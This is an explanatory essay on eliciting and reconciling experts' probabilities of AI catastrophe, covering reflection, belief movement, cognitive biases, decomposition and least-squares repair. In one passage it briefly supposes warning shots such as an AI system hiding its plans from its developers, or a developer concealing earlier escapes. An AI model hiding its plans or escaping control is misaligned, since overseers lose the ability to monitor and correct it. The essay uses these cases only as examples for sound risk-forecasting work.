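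In Dorst's example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. P_A_ET can ("planet"), but P_G_ER can't. She gets a puzzle with a solution if a fair coin landed heads, and one without if it landed tails. If there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it. Before she starts, her probability of heads is 50%.

If Haley finds a word, she should be certain of heads. If she doesn't, the ordinary calculation gives a 1/3 chance of heads, because three quarters of all cases end without a word and one third of those are heads. The weighted average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

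Dorst adds that puzzles with a solution tend to look like words, and that Haley should respond to this even though she can't always tell whether she has seen it. In his model, her probability after an unsuccessful search should be 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't:

| Case | Chance of the case | Haley's later probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% |
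| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 66.7% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33.3% |

The average is now about 58%. On Dorst's view, Haley can reasonably be 50% confident today and expect to be more confident later, because success is easier to interpret than failure. Her confidence therefore rises a lot when there is a word and falls only a little when there isn't.

The Bayesian reply is that the model is unclear about what Haley observes. If she notices that the letters look like a word, she can give that a probability beforehand, as with any other observation. If she doesn't notice, she has no grounds for answering 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other. Once every possible observation has a probability, the weighted average of her possible later opinions again equals her current one. According to the post, real people's beliefs may drift in the way Dorst describes, but this is a sign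 that some belief, present or future, is mistaken.

A commenter on the post tries to settle the dispute with a bet. Suppose Dorst's average later probability of heads is 52%. The commenter pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 48 cents for a promise that Dorst will hand over a tails ticket after the search. One of the tickets must pay, so the commenter gets $1 for 98 cents. But the bet works only if Dorst sells the promise for 48 cents today. He could answer that he now values a tails ticket at 50 cents, whatever he expects to think later. Anyone who insists on 48 cents is assuming that the predicted opinion should set today's price, which is the point in dispute.

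Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, are more cautious. They argue that a coherent person can break the reflection principle only if they don't know exactly what they believe, and that such failures are short-lived if the person reliably acts on their beliefs. If Haley writes down 2/3, for example, she can look at her answer and realize that she would have written it only if there were a word. She should then move to 100%. The drift can last only if something stops her from inferring her beliefs from her actions, such as random noise in how she turns a feeling into a number. Zollman and Dorst think such noise is plausible, but leave open what coherence requires of people who have it.

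Experts' opinions about AI risk are probably noisy in this way, and the evidence can be lopsided too. A dramatic incident may be easy to interpret, while a year without one could mean that AI systems are safe or only that nobody has detected a problem. An expert might therefore expect their estimate to drift upward. On Dorst's argument, the expert could accept the drift and keep today's estimate. On the Bayesian reply, the expert should look for a mistake in either today's estimate or the later ones.

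### When to raise today's estimate

The expert with the 100 futures puts P(C|W) at 25%, because 10 of the 40 futures with a warning shot end in catastrophe. Suppose the expert is certain to say 60% after any warning shot. The expert then gives that estimate in all 40 futures, so hearing it adds no information beyond the warning shot itself, and the count is still 10 in 40.

Now suppose the expert would be alarmed in only 16 of the 40 futures, and 8 of those 16 end in catastrophe. The alarm would be informative, since the correct probability of catastrophe after it would be 50%, although the expert's 60% would be ten points too high. But the 40 futures contain the same 10 catastrophes as before, so P(C|W) would still be 25% and the expert's overall estimate, P(C), would stay at 19%.

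So a prediction of alarm should raise today's estimate only if it gives the expert reason to think 10 in 40 is too low. To check, the expert can ask what exactly would alarm them. If it is something they already expect of a warning shot, such as an AI system hiding its plans from its developers, they can consider today how dangerous that would be. If they then find 25% too low, they should raise it, as Carlsmith did with his own estimate. If the alarm would depend on a surprising detail, such as evidence that the developer had hidden earlier escapes, the 25% should already account for a small chance of learning that.

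The expert should expect to overreact if they would be just as frightened by an incident that later proved harmless, or if similar fears have faded in the past without any reassuring news. They can then subtract the distortion. In the GPT-6 example, suppose the person thinks it equally likely that the later 50% will be correct and that it will be a fright when the evidence supports only 20%. The expected distortion is 15 points:

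| View of the later 50% | P(C) if GPT-6 is scary smart | P(C) today |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 42% |
| Equally likely to be correct or a fright | 35% | 30% |
| Only a fright | 20% | 18% |

An expert who adjusts toward their predicted later opinion only when they expect to be more worried will end up with an estimate that is too high. Carlsmith points out that people can also be less worried than they expected when they see an AI system up close. A machine that beats people at a difficult task may seem less frightening then, partly because the person still has the same apartment and the same back pain. He thinks this calmer reaction should count too, because the person may have been missing something when they were more afraid. But they may also have just got used to the technology, so a calmer reaction should be examined as carefully as a more fearful one.

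### How far people's opinions move

Experts may judge their own reactions badly, but a record of past estimates can show whether someone changes their mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test from the rule that a coherent person's expected change of opinion is zero. It compares two quantities:

- *movement* is the sum of the squares of all the changes in an estimate;
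- *uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an estimate of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a coherent person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 100% or 0%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

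The equality holds over any period, so researchers can apply it to forecasts about 2100 without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an expert raises an estimate from 20% to 50% after an incident, then returns to 20% within a year. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, but the expert is no more certain than before. One such swing may be a sound response to real evidence, but a swing after every incident suggests overreaction.

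Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose estimates moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests that it is a personal habit. An algorithm's estimates of baseball teams' chances of winning, made during games between 2006 and 2010, moved slightly too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, moved by almost exactly the right amount after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

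Overreacting to new evidence and giving too little weight to one's earlier opinion both cause excess movement. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) modelled the second habit in *Base-Rate Neglect* and found that a person's beliefs come to reflect mainly the latest evidence. An expert with this habit might let one incident outweigh ten quiet years. But laboratory experiments have commonly found that people react too little to new information, so an expert can't assume that the expected distortion is positive.

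The 20% figure also shouldn't be used to discount a predicted reaction. It comes from questions about geopolitics, and because movement is calculated from squared changes, it doesn't mean that each change was 20% too large. Researchers would also learn little from applying the test to one expert's estimates of AI catastrophe. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test's main statistical version only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 17 swings from 20% to 50% and back. A skeptic's swing from 1% to 5% and back adds only 0.0032. Researchers would therefore need the expert's forecasts on many other questions.

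The test also can't show whether people predict their own reactions correctly, because it uses only the estimates they gave at the time. Researchers could find out by adding a question to the usual four: "If there is a warning shot, what probability of catastrophe do you expect to give one month later, and one year later?" Suppose an expert with a P(C|W) of 25% answers 60% and 30%. The expert apparently expects most of the alarm to wear off, so the one-year figure is better to compare with the 25%. If a warning shot occurs, researchers can ask again at both times to see whether the alarm faded as the expert predicted.

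## Why people's answers fail to add up

An expert can understand all four questions and still give answers that conflict. Psychologists have studied conflicts like this since the 1970s, mostly by asking students about the weather, colored shapes or imaginary people. Some think the conflicts arise because people judge probability by mental shortcuts that ignore its rules, and others think people follow the rules but make random errors.

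The possible causes shift the answers in different directions. The gap is the implied P(C) minus the stated P(C). The expert with the 100 futures has coherent beliefs (40% for P(W), 25% for P(C|W), 15% for P(C|¬W) and 19% for P(C)), so any gap must come from how the expert turns those beliefs into answers.

### Unpacking

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The evidence that a description brings to mind is called its support. The judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the total support for the hypothesis and its alternative. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but people usually give the longer description a higher probability because it reminds them of more ways to die. Listing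 an event's components like this is called unpacking. Unpacking the alternative usually lowers the judged probability of the original hypothesis.

People might take the extra detail as a hint that the event is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had each person take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

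Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, used questions more like those about AI. They asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of future events, such as NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Each person answered only one question about each pair. The average answers were:

- 46% for the first event, such as the merger;
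- 43% for the first event and the second, such as a merger and a Mars walk;
- 42% for the first event without the second, such as a merger and no Mars walk.

The last two cases cover every future with a merger, so their probabilities should add up to 46%. They added up to 85%, and the sum was too high for all 12 pairs.

Catastrophes can be split in the same way, into those that follow a warning shot and those that don't. An expert who imagines each case separately may think of routes to catastrophe that they miss when answering the plain question. If the expert with the 100 futures forgets 4 of the 19 catastrophes when answering the plain question, the stated P(C) is 15%, the implied P(C) is still 19%, and the gap is +4 points.

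Listing examples in a single question can also *lower* an estimate. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people start searching their memories from the examples given, and unusual examples are a poor starting point. A question about P(C) that mentioned only far-fetched routes to extinction might therefore get a lower answer than one that mentioned none, which would widen the gap. The sixteen-scenario survey by McCaslin and colleagues made the probabilities add up to 100%, which prevented one symptom of unpacking, but forecasters could still give too much of that total to unlikely scenarios.

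### The conjunction fallacy

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and then ranked several statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

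Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that experiments designed to rule out such misunderstandings typically find the fallacy in 10% to 50% of answers. The fallacy also occurs when people bet on one-off future events, which are more like AI catastrophe than Linda's job is.

For the same reason, "an AI disaster, a feeble response and then extinction" may seem more likely than "extinction". An expert who makes this mistake can give estimates for which P(W)P(C|W) is larger than P(C), which makes the gap positive.

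The fallacy is a particular problem for a researcher who asks for P(C and W) and divides it by P(W) instead of asking for P(C|W). In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues briefly showed 45 students sets of 20 colored shapes. In some sets, for example, 30% of the shapes were red and 10% were red squares, so a third of the red shapes were squares. The students' answers averaged 35% when they were asked directly for that proportion. But they put the share of red squares at 19%, and dividing each student's answer for red squares by their answer for red shapes gave an average of 70%.

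### Answering the wrong conditional question

The inverse fallacy is giving P(W|C) when the question asks for P(C|W). In a standard medical problem, a test detects 80% of breast cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having it. Many people answer 80%, which is the chance of a positive result given cancer.

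In *The inverse fallacy*, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) asked 45 people to estimate, in a series of problems, the probability that a hypothesis was true given some data and the probability that it was false given the same data. Each pair of answers should have added up to 100%. When they didn't, the researchers could predict the error from the inverse probabilities, which are the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true and the probability of the data if it is false. Those two don't have to add up to 100%.

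In the 100 futures, 10 of the 19 catastrophes follow a warning shot and 9 don't. An expert who reverses both conditional questions will answer 53% and 47%, which imply a P(C) of about 49% instead of 19%. The two answers add up to 100%, which can help reveal the mistake. Most people who give both estimates would probably say a warning shot is more likely than a catastrophe, and in that case reversing the question about a warning shot makes the answer too high.

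Giving P(C and W) instead of P(C|W) has the opposite effect. If the expert makes this mistake on both conditional questions, the answers are 10% and 9%, which imply a P(C) of only 9.4%. This time the answers add up to the expert's stated P(C) of 19%.

It is hard to say how common either mistake would be in a survey about AI. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of the inverse fallacy when students judged shapes. The medical problem states the number people mistake for the answer, while a survey about warning shots usually doesn't. But an expert who is sure that any catastrophe would come with a warning already has a high P(W|C) in mind. For future events, people's average answers for "A and B" and "A given B" were almost the same, at 43% and 45%. Some participants may have read "and" as "given", which would also help explain why the two parts added up to 85%.

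### Random errors

Costello and Watts propose that people estimate probabilities by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. Each time, there is a small chance, d, of misreading a case, so that a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = P + d(1 − 2P)

Errors raise estimates below 50% and lower those above it. When an event is rare, there are many more chances to count it by mistake than to miss it.

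Suppose the expert with the 100 futures counts imagined futures in this way and misreads 5% of them. The stated P(C) will average 22.1% instead of 19%. Whether this also makes the answers contradict one another depends on which questions the researcher asks:

- **With the usual four questions**, the expert's answers average 41% for P(W), 26.8% for P(C|W) and 18.8% for P(C|¬W). These imply a P(C) of 22.1%, so there is no gap on average. However many mistakes the expert makes, each future counted as a catastrophe is also counted as having a warning shot or not having one.
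- **With questions about both events together**, the expert's answers average 14% for P(C and W) and 13.1% for P(C and ¬W). They add up to 27.1%, which is five points more than the stated P(C). In the model, each combination has its own chance of error, so errors inflate two small probabilities on one side of the sum and only one on the other.

The excess is d for two parts and rises by d with each further part, which could explain much of the effect of unpacking.

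In *A model of conditional probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) tested both predictions with 60 students, who each answered 50 questions about the weather in Ireland. For example, a student gave the probability of rain, of cold, of rain if it was cold and of rain if it wasn't. When the researchers applied the law of total probability to these answers, the average gap was between −2 and +2 points. When they added up the same students' answers for two combinations, such as "cold and rainy" and "cold and not rainy", the sum was 20 to 28 points too high.

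Individual students' answers could be incoherent even though the average gap was near zero. The standard deviation of the gaps was about 20 points, so the earlier expert's 7-point gap, between a stated 12% and an implied 19%, would have been unremarkable.

The test was also fairly easy to pass when the weather conditions had little connection. If someone thinks rain is about equally likely with or without wind, and gives nearly the same answer to all three questions about rain, the gap will be small whatever they say about wind. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose closely connected conditions. They asked 59 students about "icy" and "frosty" days, which are rare in England, and about "normal" and "typical" days, which are common. The implied probability was reliably higher than the stated one for icy and frosty days, reliably lower for normal days, and not clearly different for typical days.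 They found no clear gap when they asked 84 other students about more loosely connected conditions, such as "cold" and "rainy".

Their explanation is that people deliberately or unconsciously hedge. Someone who imagines ten futures and sees no catastrophe shouldn't conclude that catastrophe is impossible. Adding one imaginary case with a catastrophe and one without gives an estimate of 1 in 12, or about 8%. This pulls estimates towards 50%, just as random errors do, but Zhu and colleagues assume that it also acts on each conditional estimate separately. If d now measures the strength of the pull, their prediction for the average gap can be written as:

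gap = d(1 − 2d) × [1 − 2P(W)] × [P(C|W) − P(C|¬W)]

The probabilities on the right are the expert's underlying beliefs. The gap is positive if the expert thinks a warning shot is less likely than not and would raise the chance of catastrophe. For the expert with the 100 futures, the gap can't exceed a quarter of a point, because d(1 − 2d) is never more than one eighth. It could reach 5.5 points for an expert who thinks a warning shot is only 10% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with a warning shot and 5% without one.

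### Very small probabilities

Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. People also exaggerate the frequency of some specific causes, partly because those are easier to remember or get more attention. A dramatic AI disaster would presumably be such a cause, so experts may overestimate both P(W) and P(C).

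The, way a risk is written can affect people's judgment more than its size. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second death rate is almost twice as high. An expert who thinks of P(C) as "one in a thousand" and P(C|W) as "half a percent" may not notice that the second estimate is five times the first.

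Even a slight pull towards 50% can greatly inflate a very low estimate. Suppose a skeptic thinks a warning shot is 10% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.55% with one and 0.05% without, so that P(C) is 0.1%. If d is 1%, the skeptic's answers will average about 1.5% with a warning shot, 1.05% without one and 1.1% overall. These answers are almost perfectly coherent, but the stated P(C) is eleven times too high. The relative risk (the estimate with a warning shot divided by the overall estimate) also falls from 5.5 to 1.4, so a warning shot that would greatly change this skeptic's mind appears to matter little.

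A survey that accepts only whole percentages could also create a contradiction. The same skeptic, answering without a pull towards 50%, would have to round P(C) to 0% and P(C|W) to 1%. With a P(W) of 10%, those answers are incoherent, because P(C) would have to be at least 0.1%.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is staying too close to a number one has just seen or given. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the answer.

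An expert who estimates P(C) first might anchor the other two answers on it. Suppose the expert with the 100 futures correctly says 19%, but then moves only halfway from there to each conditional estimate, giving 22% instead of 25% and 17% instead of 15%. The implied P(C) is still 19%, because both conditional estimates have shrunk towards it in the same proportion. Anchoring has therefore made a warning shot look less important without creating a contradiction.

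If the expert gives P(C|W) first instead, that 25% may raise their answer for P(C) to 22%, making the gap −3 points if the other answers stay the same. Starting with P(C|¬W) could lower P(C) to 17%, making the gap +2 points.

An earlier question can affect later answers even when the survey doesn't involve numbers. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, describe a 1997 Gallup poll in which 76% of people called Al Gore honest and trustworthy if that question came first, but only 66% did if they had just answered the same question about Bill Clinton. A question about a frightening incident could also change an expert's next answer about catastrophe, even if they have forgotten the exact figure they gave earlier.

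### Mental shortcuts or random errors?

The strongest evidence for random errors is that the students' mistakes about the weather canceled out in some sums and not in others, as Costello and Watts had predicted. If people used shortcuts unrelated to probability theory, there would be no obvious reason for errors in three answers to cancel out an error in a fourth. Students whose answers for combinations added up to too much in one sum tended to have the same problem in others, as we would expect if some people's answers contained more random error than others'.

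Simple random errors can't explain why more than 80% of people get the Linda problem wrong. Even if someone's estimates for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" have the same average, chance will put the second above the first only about half the time. Costello and Watts attribute the rest to misunderstandings, and the lower error rates in more careful experiments support this. They later suggested that people also make more errors when judging combinations, which allows for higher rates but makes the theory harder to refute. Random errors also can't explain why listing unusual examples lowers an estimate.

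Hedging explains conditional estimates somewhat better than random errors do. When Zhu and colleagues fitted both models to each of their 59 students' average answers, hedging was the better explanation for 40 students and random errors for 18. The result was less clear when they used every individual answer, because it depended on how many cases they assumed people could imagine.

When experts' answers to the usual four questions contradict each other, random error is a reasonable first explanation. If the answers are consistently off in the same direction, there would need to be another explanation, such as unpacking or a misread question.

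### From the weather to AI catastrophe

Almost all of this evidence comes from everyday or laboratory questions. Students in Ireland can judge the weather from the thousands of days they have seen. Experts have to judge AI catastrophe by imagining futures or reasoning from arguments, because nobody has seen one. Several imagined futures may depend on the same mistaken assumption, which would make their errors much less likely to cancel out.

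The questions about NASA and Mars are closer to AI forecasting, and the answers suggest that unpacking affects predictions of unfamiliar events too. But Zhao and colleagues didn't ask for the overall probability of a Mars walk, or for its probability without a merger, so their results can't test the law of total probability. Costello and Watts report that a related rule, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), holds on average for political and economic forecasts, but that rule doesn't involve conditional estimates.

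Experts may also know the law of total probability and use it to calculate their last answer. Their gap would then be zero, even if they had misjudged everything else.

A large survey of AI experts could provide better evidence. Each possible cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Expected gap | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Positive about as often as negative | The same expert's gap changes when the survey repeats the questions |
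| Hedging | Usually small; positive if a warning shot is unlikely and raises the risk | Answers stay away from 0% and 100% |
| Unpacking | Positive | The gap shrinks when the question about P(C) describes the main routes to catastrophe |
| Inverse fallacy | Usually positive | The two conditional estimates add up to about 100% |
| "And" mistaken for "if" | Negative | The two conditional estimates add up to the stated P(C) |
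| Anchoring | Depends on the order of the questions | The gap changes when the order changes |

A small survey couldn't separate these patterns reliably. If experts' gaps varied as much as the students' did, the average gap in a survey of 22 people, as in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, would have a standard error of more than four points. With 100 experts, the standard error would be two points, just enough to distinguish an average gap of four points from zero. Skeptics' gaps would hardly affect that average, because their estimates are so low. The researchers should therefore also count the experts with positive gaps and those with negative gaps, so that a skeptic who states 0.1% and implies 0.5% counts as much as a pessimist who states 40% and implies 60%.

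## Repairing one expert's answers

A large survey might show why experts in general contradict themselves, but a researcher with one contradictory expert can ask that expert directly. The expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 12%, when their other three answers implied 19%, has to change at least one answer to make them all consistent. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that there are usually many ways to remove an inconsistency in one's opinions, and that probability theory gives no guidance on which to choose. Lindley, Tversky and Brown tried to provide that guidance in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978).

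### Asking the expert

Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, describe a common habit among decision analysts, who point out that someone's probabilities don't add up and send the person away until they do. The new numbers are coherent, but the analyst never learns why the person chose them or whether they are any better than the old ones. A more careful procedure has five steps:

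1. Confirm how the expert read each question. If the expert had different warning shots, catastrophes or dates in mind, the researcher should ask the questions again, because there may be nothing to repair.
2. Show the expert all the implied values: 19% for P(C), 7.5% for P(C|W) and 3.3% for P(C|¬W). An expert who sees only the 19% may assume that the 12% is the mistake.
3. Ask which answer the expert would give up, and why.
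4. Show what the change would commit the expert to, and let them reconsider.
5. Record the original answers, the revised ones and the reasons.

The third step follows what Brown and Lindley think sensible people do anyway. Such people work out which changes would make their answers consistent, then see which answer has the most "give".

An expert's reasons can reveal why their answers conflict. Brown and Lindley describe a senior official at a US agency that was deciding where to allow the storage of nuclear waste. He compared different kinds of harm from radiation, and judged one death to be as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and the birth of one child with a disability to be as bad as two deaths. Those answers imply that the birth was as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when he compared the two directly, he put it at 1.1 cases. He had been thinking about population growth when he compared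 sterility with death, and about personal anguish when he compared sterility with the birth. Once he saw this, he considered both in every comparison, and his answers became consistent without much trouble.

The fourth step is needed because repairs that look similar can express different opinions. Suppose the expert at 12% keeps that figure and cuts both conditional estimates in the same proportion, to 15.8% and 9.5%. The relative risk (P(C|W) divided by P(C)) is then about 1.3, the same as if the expert had kept the conditional estimates and raised P(C) to 19%. Under either repair, a warning shot would raise the expert's estimate by the same proportion, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 12% under the first and 19% under the second.

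### Which answer to trust

One argument for the conditional estimates is that people know more than they can use when they answer a broad question. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of estimating the circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they had no idea, but they would also say it was between 1,000 and 100 million. Smaller questions can help people use this kind of knowledge. An expert who imagines a warning shot has to think about how governments would respond, which the plain question about catastrophe doesn't require.

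The implied 19% is also an average of two judgments, so if their errors are independent, they partly cancel out.

One reason to favor the 12% is base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. The expert might have started from how rarely a new technology has killed even 1% of humanity, which bears on the overall estimate but is easy to forget while picturing an AI system breaking into a power grid. Unpacking is another reason to suspect the 19%, because the probabilities people give to the parts of an event tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole, and this expert's gap is in that direction. Brown and Lindley also argue that a more elaborate calculation can be less valid than a direct answer if it depends on unfamiliar hypothetical judgments.

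Experts also differ in how much work they have put into the overall estimate. McCaslin and colleagues report that some of their interviewees had already spent a long time estimating the probability of extinction caused by AI. Most had thought a great deal about the possibility but much less about its probability, and many were hesitant about the number. An estimate of 12% that an expert has defended for years deserves more weight than one given in the first minute of an interview, though the expert may also be reluctant to abandon a figure they have given in public.

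A researcher can test both explanations. If the expert lists the main routes to catastrophe and then raises the 12%, they had probably overlooked some routes. If they write down the relevant base rates and then lower the 25% and the 15%, they had probably neglected the base rates. Neither test is conclusive. Listing routes, for example, can inflate an estimate as well as remind the expert of routes they had missed.

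### When breaking a question down helps

Psychologists and forecasters use the term decomposition for replacing one hard question with several easier ones and combining the answers. The closest experiments to this case are in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), where graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. For each question, they gave either a direct probability or a set of conditional probabilities, which the researchers combined using the law of total probability. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students answered the same questions again. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which reduced random errors and made the estimates less extreme.

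Less extreme estimates help people who are overconfident about general knowledge, but they would hurt a skeptic whose estimate of 0.1% was correct.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested a different kind of decomposition, in which people multiply their answers together. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or in parts. Six of the quantities were very large numbers, and decomposition improved the estimates for five of them. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while estimates built from parts were wrong by a factor of less than two. For the four smaller numbers, decomposition usually made the estimates worse. Direct estimates of annual immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of about 5, and estimates built from parts by a factor of about 47.

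They conclude that decomposition helps when people are very uncertain about the whole, can judge the parts better, and don't make the same mistake in each part. If the estimates of two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

AI catastrophe meets the first of these conditions. It is less clear that anyone can judge P(C|W) better than P(C). The third condition probably fails, because an expert who overestimates how hard AI is to control will overestimate the danger both with and without a warning shot, and averaging won't remove the error.

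Other evidence is mixed. Connolly and Dean asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would take to complete software projects. The students' ranges were much too narrow, with almost half of the actual times falling in the extreme 1% tails, and dividing the projects into subtasks made no difference. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested two AI systems on classification tasks, such as working out what a customer wants, and found that splitting the decision into stages made one system more accurate and the other less accurate. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research that found surprisingly few direct tests of decomposition. According to the review, decomposition can also reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people.

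Another difficulty is that the researcher, not the expert, chose to divide the future by whether there is a warning shot. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide a problem differently. An expert who thinks mainly about whether one company gets far ahead of the rest may have considered the risk in each case but have only a vague view about warning shots. The researcher could ask this expert for estimates conditional on the size of the lead, and get a second implied P(C) to compare with the 19%.

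On this evidence, the implied figure deserves some weight, often more than the direct one, but it shouldn't replace the direct one automatically.

### Answers as noisy readings

Lindley and colleagues suggest a way to use both figures. They compare the researcher to a surveyor who measures the sides and angles of a triangle. Every reading contains a small error, so the readings don't quite fit the laws of geometry. The surveyor keeps them all and looks for the triangle that fits them as closely as possible.

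In the same way, they suppose that a person has underlying probabilities that are coherent, but makes errors when putting them into numbers. The researcher's task is to estimate those probabilities from the stated answers. If the errors are independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, and about the same size for each answer, and the researcher has no other information about what the person believes, the best estimate is approximately the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes to the stated answers. Statisticians call this the least-squares solution.

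Take the expert at 12%, and suppose that the 40% for P(W) is exact. The repair has to find three new values that satisfy

P(C) = 0.4 × P(C|W) + 0.6 × P(C|¬W)

and make the following sum as small as possible, with all figures in percentage points:

[P(C) − 12]² + [P(C|W) − 25]² + [P(C|¬W) − 15]²

Let P(C) rise by *t* points. A one-point change in P(C|W) changes the implied P(C) by only 0.4 points, so it does less to close the gap, and the cheapest solution moves it only 0.4 times as far as P(C). Similarly, P(C|¬W) moves 0.6 times as far. These two falls lower the implied P(C) by 0.4 × 0.4*t* + 0.6 × 0.6*t*, or 0.52*t*. The stated and implied figures start 7 points apart, so they meet when *t* + 0.52*t* = 7, which makes *t* about 4.6. The repaired answers are:

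- P(C) = 12% + 4.6 = 16.6%;
- P(C|W) = 25% − 1.8 = 23.2%;
- P(C|¬W) = 15% − 2.8 = 12.2%.

The 16.6% is also a weighted average, with about a third of the weight on the stated 12% and two thirds on the implied 19%. The implied figure gets more weight because it averages two judgments.

Equal errors are only a starting assumption. Lindley and colleagues asked a person for a range around each answer and treated a wider range as a sign of a larger error. Suppose the expert gives a range of 6–18% for P(C), but 22–28% and 12–18% for the conditional estimates. The range for P(C) is twice as wide, so its error variance (the average squared error) is four times as large. The repair therefore gives more weight to the conditional estimates and raises P(C) to 18.2%. If the conditional estimates were the less certain ones instead, P(C) would rise only to 14.3%.

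| Treatment of the answers | P(C) | With a warning shot | Without one | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 12% | 25% | 15% | 2.1 |
| Trust only the conditional estimates | 19% | 25% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Trust only P(C), scale the others | 12% | 15.8% | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| Least squares, equal errors | 16.6% | 23.2% | 12.2% | 1.4 |
| P(C) has four times the error variance | 18.2% | 24.4% | 14.1% | 1.3 |
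| The conditional estimates have four times the error variance | 14.3% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 1.5 |

Other assumptions matter less. If P(W) is as uncertain as the other answers, P(W) falls by about half a percentage point and P(C) is still 16.6%. If the errors in the three estimates of catastrophe have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, P(C) is again 16.6%, but the researcher should be less sure of it, because the repair cuts the error variance of P(C) by only a third, compared with about two thirds when the errors are independent. Lindley and colleagues found the same pattern in an example about the chance of an energy crisis.

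The 16.6% is an estimate of what the expert believes. It would be a good estimate of the risk only if that belief were accurate.

### A guarantee, and its limits

A second argument for repair doesn't assume any underlying beliefs. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, describe a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which are penalties for wrong forecasts designed so that people expect to do best by reporting what they really think. Each rule has a matching measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The theorem shows that if someone replaces an incoherent set with the nearest coherent one by that measure, the total penalty will be lower whatever happens.

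The theorem applies to the probabilities of events, so the expert's conditional estimates first have to become joint ones. The expert's answers imply a 10% chance of a catastrophe after a warning shot and a 9% chance of one without. These add up to 19%, against a stated 12%. A least-squares repair divides the seven points equally, which gives 14.3% for catastrophe overall, 7.7% for catastrophe after a warning shot and 6.7% for catastrophe without one (the last two don't quite sum to the first because of rounding). If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors, the results are:

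| What happens | Penalty for the stated set | Penalty for the repaired set |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe after a warning shot | 1.5925 | 1.5909 |
| Catastrophe without one | 1.6125 | 1.6109 |
| No catastrophe | 0.0325 | 0.0309 |

The repaired set scores better in every row, but only by 0.0016. The guarantee applies only to the total score. If there is no catastrophe, the new P(C) of 14.3% scores worse than the old 12%, and the improvement comes from the other two forecasts.

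This repair gives 14.3% rather than the earlier repair's 16.6% because it treats the joint probabilities, rather than the conditional estimates, as equally uncertain. The earlier repair doesn't have the same guarantee. If a researcher scores each conditional estimate only when its condition is met, and no catastrophe occurs, the expert's stated answers score slightly better than the repaired ones. The theorem is therefore a reason to repair an incoherent set when somebody has to use the numbers, but not a reason to prefer 14.3% to 16.6% or 19%, which also belong to coherent sets.

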